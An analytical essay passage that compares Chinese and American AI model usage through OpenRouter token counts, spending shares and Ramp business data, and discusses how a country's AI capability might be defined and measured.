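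OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, counts usage of Chinese and American models in the same way. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row in the week to 22 November. Six of the nine most popular models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

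These national totals cover only the top nine models, so about 80 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens are not assigned to a country. Even if all of those went to American models, the American total would be 99 trillion, and Chinese models would still have led in November. The September lead is less certain. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 61 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 22 trillion for American ones, out of 127 trillion. If the remaining 44 trillion all went to American models, the order would reverse.

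The lead also depends heavily on one developer, DeepSeek. Two versions of its V4.1 Flash model processed about 80 trillion tokens in the November week, nearly three quarters of the Chinese total.

OpenRouter handles a small part of the market. It processes 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day, which is about 6% of China's reported total for June. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own computers. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI therefore don't appear. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch models easily, which probably makes them more sensitive to price than most buyers.

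Chinese models' lead in tokens may not extend to spending. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, a German-language article on a Chinese state website, reports OpenRouter's figures for spending on writing software, the kind of task its customers spend most on. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. According to CFR, Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. At a fifth of the American price per token, customers would have spent slightly more on the 111 trillion Chinese tokens in November than on the 19 trillion American ones. At a twentieth, they would have spent about three and a half times as much on the American ones.

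Token counts and spending don't measure finished work. Measuring usage in tokens raises the rank of cheap, wordy models, while measuring it in spending raises the rank of expensive ones. A developer might use DeepSeek for a thousand simple jobs and Claude for ten hard ones, and which model did more work is a matter of judgment.

### What American businesses buy

American companies still buy mostly from American developers. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Nolan reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had a 43.5% market share among these businesses and OpenAI had 39.7%. Only 6.1% of the businesses that spent on AI paid for platforms that host open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January.

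The 6.1% is a poor estimate of the share of American companies that use Chinese models. These platforms also host American open-weight models, so some of those customers may not use Chinese ones. The figure also leaves out companies that download Alibaba's Qwen and run it on their own computers, because they pay no platform. Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses, and its data don't cover businesses in China.

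The same data give some support to the adoption-first view. Claude Fable 5, which many considered the most advanced model on sale, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If cheaper models are good enough for most work, a few months' lead at the frontier has little effect on most of what agents do. Fable 5's larger share of spending suggests, though, that the hardest tasks may be worth far more than their share of tokens.

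Some companies have moved work to Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document reviews that it previously gave to Claude. Harvey, an American legal software company, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3 and says Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey chose and reported the comparison itself, but even a tie would show that a buyer can match leading models on a particular job by training an open-weight model further, whatever that model's general ranking.

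### Which country's capability?

Harvey's model makes it hard to say what "a country's capability" means. Suppose a law firm in London uses Tenet, and the agent runs in an American data center. The answer depends on the definition:

| Definition of a country's capability | What to count | Country that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers can build | Its models' success on shared tasks | Mostly China, with later training in the United States |
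| What computers on its territory can run | Tasks completed on those computers | United States |
| What its businesses get done with AI | Tasks completed for them | United Kingdom |

Chinese developers also use chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's estimate includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Work there would count towards Malaysia's capacity if measured by location, and towards China's if measured by who controls the agents.

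The link between model rankings and national capacity is weakest for open-weight models. Nolan relays a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks in August to let Microsoft, Amazon and Google host Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue. A deal would give Chinese developers a larger market and more income, but the computers and much of the work would be outside China. American businesses could use the model even while Moonshot had too few chips to accept new subscribers at home. An American government could also restrict such hosting, so access to foreign chips is less dependable than owning chips.

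Each definition suits a different question. A government worried about cyberattacks may care most about the best model that a rival's developers can build, because a few copies could do serious damage. A government interested in economic growth should care more about the work that agents complete for its businesses, regardless of who made the models. A government worried about losing access in a crisis should measure the chips and models under its own control.

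Better records would make these comparisons possible. Both countries could publish token counts that separate output, new input and reread input, and state whether the counts include consumer apps. Chip estimates could include memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, and count the chips that run models separately from those that train them. Researchers could ask random samples of businesses in both countries the same questions about what work they give to agents and how much of the agents' work they accept.

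The measure closest to the formula above is the computing power used per accepted task. Testers could measure this for open-weight models by running the same set of jobs on the same chips. For closed models, they would need developers to disclose how much computing power each run used. Dividing the computing power each country has available for agents by the amount used per accepted task would give an upper limit on the number of accepted tasks its agents could produce. Usage surveys would show how much of that capacity people used.
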